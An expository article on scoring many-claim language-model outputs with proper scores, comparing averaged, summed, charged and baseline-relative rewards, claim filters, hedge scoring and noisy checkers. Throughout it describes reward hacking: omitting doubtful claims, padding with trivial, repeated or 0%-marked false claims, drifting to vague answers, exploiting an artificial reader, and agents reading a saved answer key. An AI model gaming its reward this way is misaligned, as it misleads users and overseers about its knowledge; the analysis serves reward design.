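A model asked to describe the Suez Canal chooses how many claims to make and which ones. Suppose a program splits the response into atomic claims, each stating one checkable fact. The model attaches a confidence to each claim, and a checker labels the claim true or false. A proper score then rewards honest confidence on each claim. But training needs a single reward for the whole response, and how the designer combines the scores determines which claims increase that reward.

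### Means, sums and offsets

Suppose the model knows five claims with a 0.99 chance of being true and five with a 0.7 chance. It could also add ten guesses with a 0.2 chance, or ten claims that it knows are false, each marked 0%. With honest confidences, the expected rewards are:

| Response | Mean Brier | Summed Brier | Summed Brier, plus 0.25 per claim | Summed correctness minus Brier | Same, minus 0.36 per claim |
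|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No claims | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Five safe claims | −0.010 | −0.05 | 1.20 | 4.90 | 3.10 |
| Safe and doubtful claims | −0.110 | −1.10 | 1.40 | 7.35 | 3.75 |
| The same ten, plus ten guesses | −0.135 | −2.70 | 2.30 | 7.75 | 0.55 |
| The same ten, plus ten false claims | −0.055 | −1.10 | 3.90 | 7.35 | 0.15 |

A different option does best in each column. If the mean penalty is what counts, the model should make only the safe claims, because leaving out the doubtful ones cuts the mean from 0.110 to 0.010. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) prove the same result in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* for people who choose which questions to forecast. A forecaster whose mean penalty is 0.09 should skip every event with a probability between 10% and 90%, even if they know the probability exactly. A forecast between 30% and 70% would raise the mean whatever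 the outcome, since its penalty is always more than 0.3² = 0.09.

Each omission also raises the standard for the remaining claims. Once the mean penalty has fallen to 0.010, even a claim with a 0.98 chance of being true raises it. A model that fully follows this incentive writes only its safest claim. Averaging the RLCR reward (correctness minus the Brier score) creates the same incentive, since dropping the doubtful claims raises the mean reward from 0.74 to 0.98.

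If the designer sums the Brier scores instead, every uncertain claim lowers the total, so an empty response scores best. Adding a positive offset for each claim counters this but encourages padding. With an offset of 0.25, a claim's expected score is 0.25 − p(1 − p) = (p − 0.5)², which is never negative. A certainly false claim marked 0% earns the full 0.25, as much as a certainly true one marked 100%. With a smaller offset, the model would leave out uncertain claims but could still pad its response with false ones marked 0%.

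Suppose the reward is correctness minus the Brier score, summed over all claims. If the model reports its true confidence p in a claim, that claim adds p² in expectation, just as a single answer does in RLCR. A claim that is certain to be false adds nothing, but a guess with a 0.2 chance of being right adds 0.04, so the model maximizes its expected reward by including every claim that might be right.

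### A charge for each claim

The last column of the table subtracts a fixed penalty k for each claim. An honestly labelled claim then earns p² − k, so it is worth including only if p is above √k. This threshold is 0.6 for a penalty of 0.36 and 0.9 for a penalty of 0.81. The penalty doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence, so the reward stays proper. Under RLCR, giving a reward of s for not answering a question has the same effect as subtracting s from the reward for answering.

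A charge takes little compute, but it requires the same confidence for a medicine's dose as for the date of its discovery. It also makes the reward depend on how the text is divided into claims. Suppose the charge is 0.36 per claim, and the model gives the canal's opening year a 0.9 chance of being right and the month another 0.9, independently of each other. The single claim "It opened in November 1869" then has a 0.81 chance and earns 0.81² − 0.36 ≈ 0.30, while separate claims for the month and year earn 0.90 in total. The model could also add that the canal opened after 1850 and before 1900, and each addition would earn more than 0.45.

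A charge also doesn't distinguish informative claims from trivial ones. "The Suez Canal is a waterway" scores 0.64, the maximum for any claim when k is 0.36.

### Trivial and repeated claims

Repeating safe claims also improves the model's score when penalties are averaged. If the model adds forty paraphrases of its safe claims to the ten original claims, the mean Brier penalty falls from 0.110 to 0.030, although every doubtful claim remains.

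Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Core*, showed how far trivial and repeated claims can inflate FActScore, an existing measure of accuracy. FActScore breaks a generated biography into short claims, checks them against Wikipedia and reports the share that Wikipedia supports. A biography that only repeated "Biden is a human" ten times would earn a perfect score. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct and the much weaker GPT-2 to write biographies full of trivial facts or repetitions, then scored the results with and without Core, their filter for claims.

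| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, trivial | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trivial | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.4% |

On FActScore without the filter, GPT-2 wrote trivialities and outscored the ordinary Mistral model by 28 points. Repetition didn't work for GPT-2, and Jiang and colleagues suspect this is because a model must know something about a person before it can repeat it. In another test, they falsified about half of the supported facts in good biographies and appended trivial or repetitive sentences. With enough of these sentences, the altered biographies scored higher than the originals on FActScore, but never on the filtered version.

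Core runs after a text has been split into claims and before the claims are checked. It first weights each claim by its informativeness, −log P(claim | background). The background is a list of statements that are true of almost any subject, such as "this person exists" or "this person is famous", and a language-inference model estimates the probability. Core then selects the set of claims with the largest total weight in which no claim implies another. For example, it can't select both "Michael Collins was a pilot" and "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11", and the weights favour the second. The selection can also catch a model that lists every possibility. If a text claims that a coin landed heads and tails, Core keeps the combined claim, which is false, rather than the two halves, one of which must be true.

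The filter does not use the stated confidence or the label, so a proper score for the remaining claims stays proper. But it needs a background list for each kind of text and reliable judgements about which claims imply others. On medical answers scored by checking claims against search results, Core lowered the score for trivial text from 83.6% to 4.2%, but also lowered the score for ordinary text from 83.4% to 71.3%.

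Core doesn't stop a model from omitting claims. The filtered score is still the share of claims that are supported, so a model can reach 100% by making only one informative, high-confidence claim. Jiang and colleagues did not train a model to maximize the filtered score, and they warn that the filter may not catch every kind of manipulation.

### Scoring against a baseline forecast

A designer can build informativeness into the reward by comparing the model with a baseline forecaster. For each claim, the baseline gives a probability b, and the model earns its own Brier reward minus the baseline's:

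−(q − a)² + (b − a)².

In expectation the two p(1 − p) terms cancel, which leaves (p − b)² − (q − p)². The best report is still q = p, and an honest claim earns (p − b)², so the model earns more the further its knowledge moves p from the baseline b. Subtracting the baseline's score keeps the reward proper as long as the model's report can't influence b, whereas dividing by it, as in the meteorologists' skill score, would generally make the reward improper.

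The next table uses invented but plausible probabilities to compare this reward with the charge of 0.36.

| Claim about the Suez Canal | Model's p | Baseline's b | Correctness minus Brier, with charge | Against baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is a waterway | 1 | 1 | 0.64 | 0 |
| It opened in 1869 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| It has no locks | 0.99 | 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| It has locks | 0.01 | 0.7 | −0.36 | 0.48 |

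The trivial claim now earns no reward. But "It has locks", marked 1%, earns as much as "It has no locks", marked 99%, because the two carry the same information. A program can replace any claim marked below 50% with its negation, which keeps such false statements out of the text and leaves the reward unchanged.

The offset of 0.25 in the first table is a special case of this reward, with a baseline that gives every claim 50%. The model can beat that baseline by stating anything certain, however trivial. A better baseline might be a smaller language model that sees only the question and the claim. This adds a second model call for each claim, and it rewards the model for finding claims that the baseline predicts poorly, such as obscure details, instead of facts that the user needs. Core counters this with an optional relevance judgement that sets the weight of off-topic claims to zero.

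If the baseline never changes, the model also earns a reward again for each paraphrase of a claim. The designer can filter out repetitions, or compute the baseline's probability for each claim given the earlier claims and confidences. A small penalty per claim would also discourage claims that add very little. With a penalty of 0.01, a claim is worth including only if the model's probability differs from the baseline's by more than 0.1.

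### What forecasting platforms tried

Forecasting platforms publish questions about future events and rank volunteers by the accuracy of their probabilities. The platform writes the questions, so volunteers can't improve their records by adding claims of their own, but they can choose which questions to answer.

Comparing each forecaster with the crowd makes hard and easy questions more comparable, but forecasters still have an incentive to skip questions if the platform averages the results. Suppose the crowd puts an event at 5% and a forecaster knows it won't happen. If the forecaster says 0%, their penalty is only 0.05² = 0.0025 lower than the crowd's. Sempere and Lawsen observe that good forecasters have an average advantage of at least 0.05, so a good forecaster would lower their average by answering, even though the answer is perfect.

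Summing the advantages solves that problem but creates an incentive to copy. If three people forecast 20%, 50% and 80%, their average penalty is 0.31 whatever happens. A fourth person who copies their mean, 50%, has a penalty of 0.25 and so gains 0.06 without knowing anything about the question. The same incentive would appear in training if the designer compared a model with the average score of several baseline models and the model could predict their forecasts. Averaging the baselines' forecasts first and scoring the result as a single baseline removes this incentive, because copying that forecast gives an advantage of zero.

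Metaculus, one of the larger forecasting platforms, ran into the problem with averages when it redesigned its rankings in 2023. It first ranked users by their mean Peer score, which compares a forecaster with everyone else on the same question. The leaders were lucky people who had forecast fewer than five questions. When Metaculus required at least 30 questions, the leaders were users who had answered between 30 and 40, and changing the minimum moved this cluster with it. Metaculus then gave users with fewer than 40 questions enough imaginary ones, each scored 0, to reach 40. Its *Medals FAQ* describes a later version based on how long each forecast stood, with an adjustment for users whose total is below the equivalent of 30 full questions.

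A designer could divide the summed RLCR reward by 20 when a response contains fewer than 20 claims, and by the number of claims otherwise. Up to 20 claims, adding any claim with some chance of being true raises the expected reward. Beyond 20, adding a claim raises it only if the claim's own expected reward, p², is above the average so far. This wouldn't work with the plain Brier reward, because its maximum is 0 and each claim short of 20 would count as a perfect forecast.

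Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a tournament score that is a weighted sum of Peer scores, with a skipped question counting as 0. Highly correlated questions typically get a lower weight, which limits how much a forecaster can gain from a single insight. The platform also hides the crowd's forecast at the start of many tournament questions so that forecasters can't copy it.

BenRoesch, an Effective Altruism Forum commenter who writes as someone involved in running forecasting tournaments, said that question selection was a far smaller problem in practice than getting people to forecast at all. Low participation need not be a problem in training, because the designer can require the model to answer every question.

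### Fixing the questions or the required facts

Sempere and Lawsen's most direct remedy is to require a forecast on every question. They also suggest replacing each missing forecast with the crowd's median and averaging over all questions, so that skipping a question no longer improves the average. For an open-ended task, a program could ask the model the same twenty questions about every person whose biography it writes, and score those answers instead of the biography. The model then couldn't raise its score by choosing safe, trivial or repeated claims. But somebody has to write the questions, and the reward doesn't cover anything in the biography that falls outside them.

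Alternatively, the designer can let the model choose its claims and list the facts that a good response should contain. Suppose the reward for each claim is its correctness minus its Brier score and a fixed 0.36, with a bonus of 0.3 if the claim correctly states a listed fact. If the model reports its honest confidence p, a claim about a listed fact has an expected reward of p² + 0.3p − 0.36, which is positive when p is above about 0.47. For other claims, p must still be above 0.6. The bonus depends only on whether the claim is correct, so reporting honest confidence still maximizes the expected reward.

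Reference lists take a lot of work to write, and the model gets no extra reward for a true, useful fact that the list's writer overlooked. Counting claims is a poor substitute for such a list. Jiang and colleagues note that measures of factual accuracy often use a length penalty to discourage omissions, but a text with more distinct facts doesn't necessarily cover more of what matters.

### Several answers to one question

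Some questions have several right answers, or one that the model can't identify. A doctor with an incomplete patient history, for example, may want three possible diagnoses and a probability for each. Tan and colleagues trace the scoring of such lists to Shuford and co-authors in 1966. When that scheme is applied to language models, the model lists N options with a confidence for each and receives a fixed bonus if the correct answer is among them.

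Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained Qwen3-8B to give three different answers in one response, with a confidence for each. Their reward is the number of correct answers minus the mean Brier penalty over the three. With honest confidences, each answer contributes

p − p(1 − p)/3 = (2p + p²)/3,

which rises with p, so the model does best to list the three most likely answers. Because the number is fixed, leaving out doubtful answers or adding extra ones can't raise the reward. The incentive for honest confidence is weaker than in RLCR, however. Misstating one confidence by 0.2 costs 0.013 instead of 0.04, while an extra correct answer is still worth about 1.

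The researchers compared this model with an RLCR model that they sampled three times. In DDXPlus, the task is to give diagnoses, and several are often correct. Each HotpotQA question has one right answer, but one or both of the relevant paragraphs are missing. MBPP contains short programming tasks.

| Test | Training | Correct answers per set of three | Accuracy of top answer | ECE of top answer | Tokens per set |
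|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus | One answer | 0.65 | 55% | 0.02 | 1,378 |
| DDXPlus | Three answers | 0.77 | 43% | 0.01 | 510 |
| HotpotQA | One answer | 0.22 | 17% | 0.13 | 1,782 |
| HotpotQA | Three answers | 0.27 | 19% | 0.31 | 622 |
| MBPP | One answer | 0.89 | 27% | 0.53 | 518 |
| MBPP | Three answers | 1.38 | 48% | 0.37 | 251 |

The "top answer" is the first in the list for the three-answer model and a randomly chosen sample for the other model. Training on lists produced more correct answers on every test and used less than half the tokens, because the model reasoned only once. But on DDXPlus the accuracy of the top answer fell by 12 points, which makes the list a worse choice for a user who will act only on the first diagnosis.

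On HotpotQA, calibration was also worse than with single answers. Puri and colleagues found that the model's confidences in its three answers tended to add up to 1, as if one of them had to be right, but the correct answer was among them less than 30% of the time. Lower confidences would have earned a higher reward, and the format rule allowed them, since it required only that the total not exceed 1. Reinforcement learning still didn't correct the problem, perhaps because the model rarely produced lower totals.

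Requiring answers to differ also works only as well as the test for difference. On MBPP, two programs count as different if their syntax trees differ. Puri and colleagues illustrate the diversity of their method's answers with three programs that check whether two numbers have the same number of digits. Two of them convert both numbers to text and compare the lengths, differing only in which intermediate result they store in a variable. Some of the extra correct answers on MBPP may therefore be the same solution written twice.

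## Scoring vague and hedged wording

A model that is unsure when the Suez Canal opened could make a broad claim, such as "It opened in the 1860s", which is clearly true or false but would be true for any of ten years. It could instead write "It transformed world trade", which has no clear truth condition because nobody has agreed how much trade must change to count as transformed. Or it could write "It probably opened in 1869", which is precise but contains a verbal hedge, a word that expresses confidence without giving a number.

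A reward that compares a stated confidence with a label can mishandle broad claims, vague claims and hedges. The model can honestly state high confidence in a broad claim, so it can earn more reward by being less specific. If a sentence about trade is vague, the checker must either apply its own standard or leave the sentence unscored. A hedge such as "probably" gives the program no number to put into the formula. If the program ignores the hedge, it penalizes the model as if it had claimed certainty. If the checker judges the whole sentence, "The canal probably opened in 1869" can pass even when the canal opened in another year, because a probable claim can still be false.

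Evaluations commonly leave unclear claims out of the score. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, used a language model to filter out subjective claims before computing the accuracy of biographies. In their sample biography of the racing car designer Rory Byrne, the model gave 75% confidence that he had worked for teams like Ferrari and McLaren, but was "certain" of his profound impact on Formula 1 cars.

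A reward with the same filter would not penalize such sentences. If it deducts 0.36 for each checked claim, an honest claim with a 0.5 chance of being right loses a net 0.11 on average, while an uncheckable one loses nothing. The designer can instead apply the deduction to every claim, checkable or not. The model then earns a higher reward by replacing "transformed world trade" with something a checker can settle, such as "shortened the voyage from London to Mumbai by at least a third".

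### Why the emptiest claim wins

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.3 to the canal having opened in 1869, 0.8 to the 1860s, and 1 to the nineteenth century. If the checker accepts answers at all three levels of detail and the reward is correctness minus the Brier score, the expected reward is p², where p is the probability assigned to the answer. The nineteenth-century answer therefore has the highest expected reward.

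The designer can correct this by subtracting a baseline's score, as in the previous section, this time with the logarithmic score. Suppose the baseline spreads its probability evenly over the hundred years of the century, which gives it a chance b for each claim. The model then earns ln(q/b) if the claim is true and ln((1 − q)/(1 − b)) if it is false. With honest confidence, the average is

p ln(p/b) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − b)).

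For the decade this is 0.8 × ln 8 + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9) ≈ 1.36.

| Claim | Model's p | Correctness minus Brier | Baseline's b | Logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1869 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.78 |
| It opened in the 1860s | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.1 | 1.36 |
| It opened in the nineteenth century | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Now the decade scores highest, and the century gets no reward because it was already certain under the baseline. Subtracting a Brier baseline would also favour the decade here, but it gives little extra reward for narrowing a claim further, because baseline chances of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 are nearly the same on the Brier scale. If the model gave the year a probability of 0.6 and the decade 0.9, the Brier version would still reward the decade more (0.64 against 0.35), while the logarithmic version would reward the year more (2.09 against 1.76).

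The model could also make claims at two levels of precision, giving 80% confidence that the canal opened in the 1860s and 30% that it opened in 1869. Suppose the program combines these into one forecast over the hundred years, spreading the remaining 50% evenly over the other years of the decade and 20% evenly over the years outside it. The expected gain is then 1.58. Scoring the two claims separately would give 2.14, because it would reward the model twice for the information they share.

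In practice, models do drift towards saying less. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes models that reduced their errors by giving overly brief or uninformative answers. One countermeasure, a reward for being judged more informative than the original model, added few claims. Another rewarded the number of claims relative to the original model, and exposed a trade-off between quantity and accuracy. Counting claims also doesn't measure precision, since a claim that gives a year and one that gives only a century each count as one. In Band and colleagues' biographies, a model trained to imitate texts with confidence statements got 44.5% of its claims right, compared with 39.9% for a model trained with reinforcement learning for factual accuracy. The researchers attribute the first model's surprising advantage to a larger share of less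 precise claims.

### What the prior leaves open

The choice of baseline probabilities can change which claim scores highest. If the baseline is spread evenly over a thousand years, the century scores 2.30 instead of 0, though the decade still leads with 3.19. If the baseline instead reflects some canal history and gives the 1860s a 50% chance, spread evenly over the ten years, the decade scores only 0.19 and the year 0.32. The model then does better to name the year, even though that year is probably wrong.

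*Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026) uses a thousand-year prior for dates. A correct answer receives an information gain G that depends on its level of detail, a wrong answer receives −1 and no answer receives 0. Answering therefore has a positive expected reward only if the probability of being correct is above 1/(1 + G). Less informative claims need a higher probability, at least two thirds when G is 0.5 and five sixths when G is 0.2. When the evaluation left out the penalty for wrong answers, fine-tuning still raised the informativeness rewards of three models on dates but lowered those of a fourth, Qwen.

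A designer can also set the value of each level directly. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (2024) compares an answer with a list of correct answers ordered from fine to coarse. A match at level i has an informativeness of exp(−λ(i − 1)), and an answer with no match gets 0. In the Suez example, the decade has the highest expected informativeness when λ is between about 0.22 and 0.98. The century scores highest below that range and the year above it. The paper proposed the measure for evaluation. As a reward, it would not penalize wrong guesses, and the formula does not determine λ.

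*Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification* (2026) avoids fixed weights. It trains models to name what is in a picture, a task for which they tend to give generic labels. A wrong label earns 0, and a correct one earns a reward if it is either specific or at least as informative as the best prediction the model can currently make. This rule doesn't push a model to name a species it can't recognize. However, the standard depends on the model's current ability, so a model that stopped producing specific labels might lower the standard for its generic ones.

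Psychologists studied this trade-off long before language models. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster (1995) had people rank estimates by preference, and described a conflict between accuracy and informativeness, since coarse estimates are more likely to be accurate but convey less. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people who could choose how precise to be often gave answers they weren't confident in to be informative, particularly when they knew little. Answering "don't know" let them avoid the conflict. A forum post that Matthew Mandelkern co-wrote similarly suggests that people who seem overconfident may give narrow guesses because they want to be informative, even if their beliefs are reasonable.

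In a follow-up to their earlier study, Yaniv and Foster (1997) argued that an estimate should be judged by the communication between the person who gives it and the person who uses it. A uniform prior doesn't account for this. A reader who wants to know whether Queen Victoria could have sailed through the canal needs only the decade it opened, while one answering a quiz needs the year.

### Making doubtful claims less specific

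A program can also adjust the level of detail after the model has written its text. This doesn't reward the model for being vague, so it creates no new incentive during training. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) describes one such method, Selective Abstraction. The model writes a response, splits it into atomic claims and states its confidence in each. For every claim below a chosen confidence threshold, it writes progressively less specific versions, ending with no claim at all, and states its confidence in those too. The program keeps the most specific version above the threshold, and the model rewrites the chosen claims as a coherent text.

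To measure how much information survives, the researchers count how many entities a claim could describe:

information = 1 − ln(number that fit the claim) / ln(number of that type).

The public database Wikidata lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. These counts give "born in London" a specificity score of 0.39, "born in England" 0.28, and "is a person" 0.

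Goren and colleagues tested five models on biographies from FActScore and on questions from LongFact, which covers many subjects. They compared Selective Abstraction with deleting doubtful claims, using the area under a curve that plots the error rate against the share of information kept (lower is better). Abstraction reduced this area by an average of 20.7% on biographies (35.6% for GPT-5.2) and 13.2% on LongFact. Compared with a stronger alternative, in which the model rewrites each doubtful claim freely without an ordered sequence, abstraction reduced the area by only 7.1% on biographies and 8.3% on LongFact. One model did slightly worse on biographies with abstraction than with free rewriting.

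The information measure would need changes before it could serve as a reward. It gives "born in London" 0.39 even if the person was born in Leeds, so a reward would have to count only correct claims. The measure also favours obscure details over facts that the reader needs, as does the baseline in the previous section. *Granuscore* (2026) measures how coarse a sentence is without needing a reference answer, but it doesn't measure whether the sentence is true or useful either.

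Conformal methods add a statistical guarantee by using labelled examples to choose a threshold that keeps the error rate on similar new questions below a target with high probability. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024) applies this to a "back-off" that removes unreliable claims. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, broaden claims instead of removing them. For each SimpleQA question, they sampled 100 answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and grouped those with the same meaning. Starting from the most common answer, they gradually added the most similar alternatives, and GPT-4o wrote a claim broad enough to cover each set. For the birthplace of the performer Pepi Litman, "Kiev" became "a major cultural and historical center of Ukraine". They then used labelled questions to set the share of sampled answers that a claim had to cover.

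Accuracy on the held-out questions stayed within the guaranteed range and close to its lower limit, so the method broadened claims little more than the target required. But the guarantee covers only correctness, and Jiang and colleagues deliberately chose a loss that does not penalize generality. When they fine-tuned a model to rewrite claims at a requested confidence level, it first reduced "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994" to just the year 1994. At a higher confidence level, it wrote that he was born on a day that is "not a typical or common birthdate". A reward based on this loss would favour vague sentences like this.

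### Scoring the text through a reader

Band and colleagues score a text by how well a reader can predict answers from it. They take a trivia question with a known answer and turn it into a broad request, such as a request for a paragraph about the question's subject. The model writes the paragraph without seeing the question. A reader then sees the paragraph and the question and gives a probability to each possible answer. The model's reward is the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the correct answer.

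The question comes from outside the text, so the model can't raise its reward by choosing easy claims. Suppose the question is when the Suez Canal opened, and the reader knows only that it was in the nineteenth century. A paragraph that repeats the century leaves 1% on each year and scores ln 0.01 ≈ −4.61. If the model believes there is an 80% chance that the canal opened in the 1860s and says so, its paragraph scores −3.24 on average, assuming the reader spreads the probability evenly within and outside the decade. The gain of 1.36 is the same as in the earlier table, but here the prior is the reader's own knowledge. Saying that the canal "transformed world trade" adds nothing to the score because it doesn't change the reader's forecast, and "probably" is scored as whatever probability the reader takes it to mean.

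Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B in two stages. They first sampled several paragraphs for each request, had another language model summarize them with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared, and trained the model on these summaries. They then applied the reader reward with PPO. Human readers would have been too slow, so one small model extracted the possible answers and another gave each a probability. One penalty kept the probabilities adding up to 1, and another kept the model close to its starting point so that it wouldn't exploit the artificial reader's mistakes.

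Human readers then answered TriviaQA questions from the finished paragraphs. The researchers told them to ignore what they already knew.

| Training | Accuracy of readers' top answer | Readers' ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for correct answers | 59.6% | 0.404 |
| Imitating summaries with confidence statements | 57.4% | 0.163 |
| The same, then the reader reward | 60.1% | 0.116 |

Most of the improvement in calibration came from having the model state any confidence at all. The reader reward lowered the ECE by a further 0.047 while recovering the lost accuracy. Calibration transferred less well to biomedical questions, where the ECE with an artificial reader was 0.342, compared with 0.620 after training for correct answers alone. Band and colleagues point out that many of the trained model's confidence statements were percentages, so the experiment is weaker evidence about words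 than about numbers.

### A listener who accepts or rejects

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, used a listener who only decides whether to believe an answer. They sampled ten responses to each of 10,000 trivia questions. A second language model read each response with the answer itself blanked out, so that it had to judge by the phrasing, and gave a probability of accepting it. Probabilities above 0.66, the median, counted as acceptance. The researchers then trained the speaker on pairs of better and worse responses, ranked as follows:

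1. correct and accepted, or wrong and rejected (equally good)
2. correct and rejected
3. wrong and accepted.

This ranking is not a proper score. It only checks whether the listener's probability is above or below 0.66, so the model has no incentive to distinguish 70% from 99%. It also has the same loophole as the Brier score alone, because a wrong answer that sounds doubtful ranks as high as a correct one that sounds sure. The training pairs came from a fixed set of responses that the model gave before this training, which probably limited the damage. The models were generally about as accurate as before on the questions they answered. But the share of questions that Mistral-7B did not answer rose from 0.8% to 25.3%, although none of its training examples abstained.

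Human listeners, tested on about 80 questions for each version, accepted 17 wrong answers, down from 32, while the number of correct answers they accepted barely changed (31 and 30). On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the share of truthful answers rose from 0.27 to 0.55, but informativeness fell from 0.99 to 0.90.

The model also learned to signal confidence through tone and detail. When asked which month Pearl Harbor was attacked, it answered December with 100% confidence and gave the reason "Pearl Harbor. Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues warn that users may find this tone offputting. Added details are a more serious problem for a reward, because the checker compares only the short answer with the reference and so would not penalize a false detail that makes a correct answer sound more authoritative.

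### Matching the hedge to the model's own uncertainty

Later work often drops the reader's forecast and compares the wording with the model's own uncertainty. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) measures that uncertainty by sampling the model repeatedly and checking how often the answers conflict. A second model estimates how probable each claim sounds from its wording. The score is how closely the two estimates agree, averaged evenly over confidence levels. Current leading models typically score 0.5 to 0.7 out of 1, which is poor if agreement is one minus the gap between the estimates, because a model that always sounded certain would then score about 0.5.

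Better prompts help to some extent, and *MetaFaith* (2025) reports improvements of up to 61% without a loss in performance. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) instead fine-tunes the model on its own answers, with hedges added to match its confidence, estimated by sampling. The hedges are chosen from a table based on human usage. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) found that most models' hedges are poorly calibrated by default, though on one set of questions a fine-tuned model's hedges gave better confidence estimates than stated numbers did.

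Faithful wording can still be badly calibrated. A model that gives the same wrong answer, "1859", in every sample is faithful when it writes "certainly 1859". Faithfulness would also be risky as a reward, because the model could raise its score by answering more consistently without hedging any better. A proper score avoids this by comparing the report with the outcome. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), whose method rewrites hedges after the model has answered, acknowledges that the result can be no better than the confidence estimate it starts from.

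### What readers take "likely" to mean

Scoring words through a reader works only if the reader understands them as users do, and users disagree. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) pools human studies and reports averages of 0.85 for "very likely", 0.72 for "quite likely" and 0.59 for "somewhat likely". In one of the studies, though, the middle half of readings for "likely" ran from 0.55 to 0.85. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites readings of "possible" from 17% to 89%, and notes that people read the same word as a higher probability when the event is common.

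This spread lowers the average Brier reward, just as it does when a model varies its own stated confidence. If a claim has a 0.7 chance of being true and one reader takes "likely" as 0.55 and another as 0.85, each loses 0.0225 compared with a reader who was told "70%". In general, the average loss is

(average reading − p)² + variance of the readings.

If a designer averages the readings first and then scores the result, they get 0.70 and see no loss. Averaging the readers' separate scores instead keeps the variance in the reward, which then favours numbers or words that people understand alike. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* also keeps the spread, by representing a hedge as a probability distribution instead of a single value.

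A single artificial reader gives an ambiguous word only one interpretation, so the model isn't penalized for the ambiguity and only has to learn which number this reader attaches to the word. If the reader takes "very likely" as 0.6, the model maximizes its expected reward by writing "very likely" for claims with a 0.6 chance, and people who read it as 0.85 will trust those claims too much. An artificial reader's interpretation can also depend on the claim itself. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes earlier evidence that language models' readings of probability words shift with their prior belief in the statement, far more than people's do. A model trained on such a reader would have to hedge a popular misconception more strongly than people need, to bring the reader's forecast down. This is one reason to blank out the answer, as Stengel-Eskin and colleagues did, though a reader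 of a long text usually needs to see it.

Training with several different readers reduces the reward the model can get by exploiting any one reader's habits, and testing on people or on a reader not used in training can reveal habits the model has picked up. A simpler option is to fix a short list of words in advance and assign each a probability, as some clinical and intelligence services do. The program can then score "likely" as 0.7 with an ordinary proper score, and users can see the same list. Users who never look at the list may still read the word differently, so the model should print the number beside it where the difference matters.

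## Settling whether a claim is true

Even a precise claim with a numerical confidence must be labeled true or false before a program can score it. Suppose the stored reference answer to the Suez question is 1859, the year construction began. A model that correctly answers "1869" with 95% confidence then gets −0.90 under the Brier score. If errors of this kind are common in the same source, RLCR rewards the model for learning to answer "1859" with high confidence.

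A proper score elicits the probability that the checker will accept the claim, which equals the probability that the claim is true only if the checker's labels track the truth. Meteorologists have the same problem because they compare forecasts with measurements that contain errors. *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (2018) points out that a proper score favours the distribution of the recorded observations rather than that of the hidden true state. For language models, *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) expresses the best report as the average label among answers given with that confidence.

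### Five kinds of checker

| Checker | Typical errors | Cost per label | Delay | Can wording sway it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | Wrong references; right answers in an unexpected form | Very low once written | None | Hardly |
| Later event | Ambiguous questions; chance outcomes | Low | Days to years | No, unless the forecast affects the event |
| Program check | Cases that the tests miss | Low | Seconds | Not by argument, but code can be fitted to the tests |
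| Model with retrieval | Missing or misread sources | Moderate | Seconds to minutes | Yes |
| Human judge | Haste, lack of expertise | High | Minutes to days | Yes |

Reference answers can be wrong. Ravikumar cites an audit that found errors in 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, and in 57% of its virology questions. Matching an answer to the reference adds errors too. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule-based checker that rejects 12/36 because the reference is 1/3. It also cites a study in which more than 38% of the answers such a checker had rejected were correct.

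When a claim is a forecast, later events can settle whether it was true without an annotator. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) had models forecast real events and rewarded them with a proper score once the events had resolved. To avoid the wait, a designer can use past events and hide everything published after a cutoff date, but a model that searches the web may find the outcome. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) describes three filters to prevent this. The first blocks prediction-market sites, the second removes results dated after the cutoff, and the third uses a language model to judge each remaining result.

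An exact checker also fails if the model can read the answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that in early test runs, agents had access to folders with saved evaluation outputs and read the answer key.

Model checkers can label claims that have no stored answer. However, *Calibrated Decision Rewards* lists evidence that these checkers give badly overconfident probabilities, are sensitive to the order of the options, and can be fooled by a single token. The strongest checkers sample many long critiques, which takes a large share of the compute in each training step. Retrieval gives a checker better evidence, but the checker can still misread it.

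### Random errors in the labels

Let e₀ be the share of false claims that the checker accepts and e₁ the share of true claims that it rejects. If these rates are the same for all claims, the best report for a claim with probability p is

e₀ + (1 − e₀ − e₁)p.

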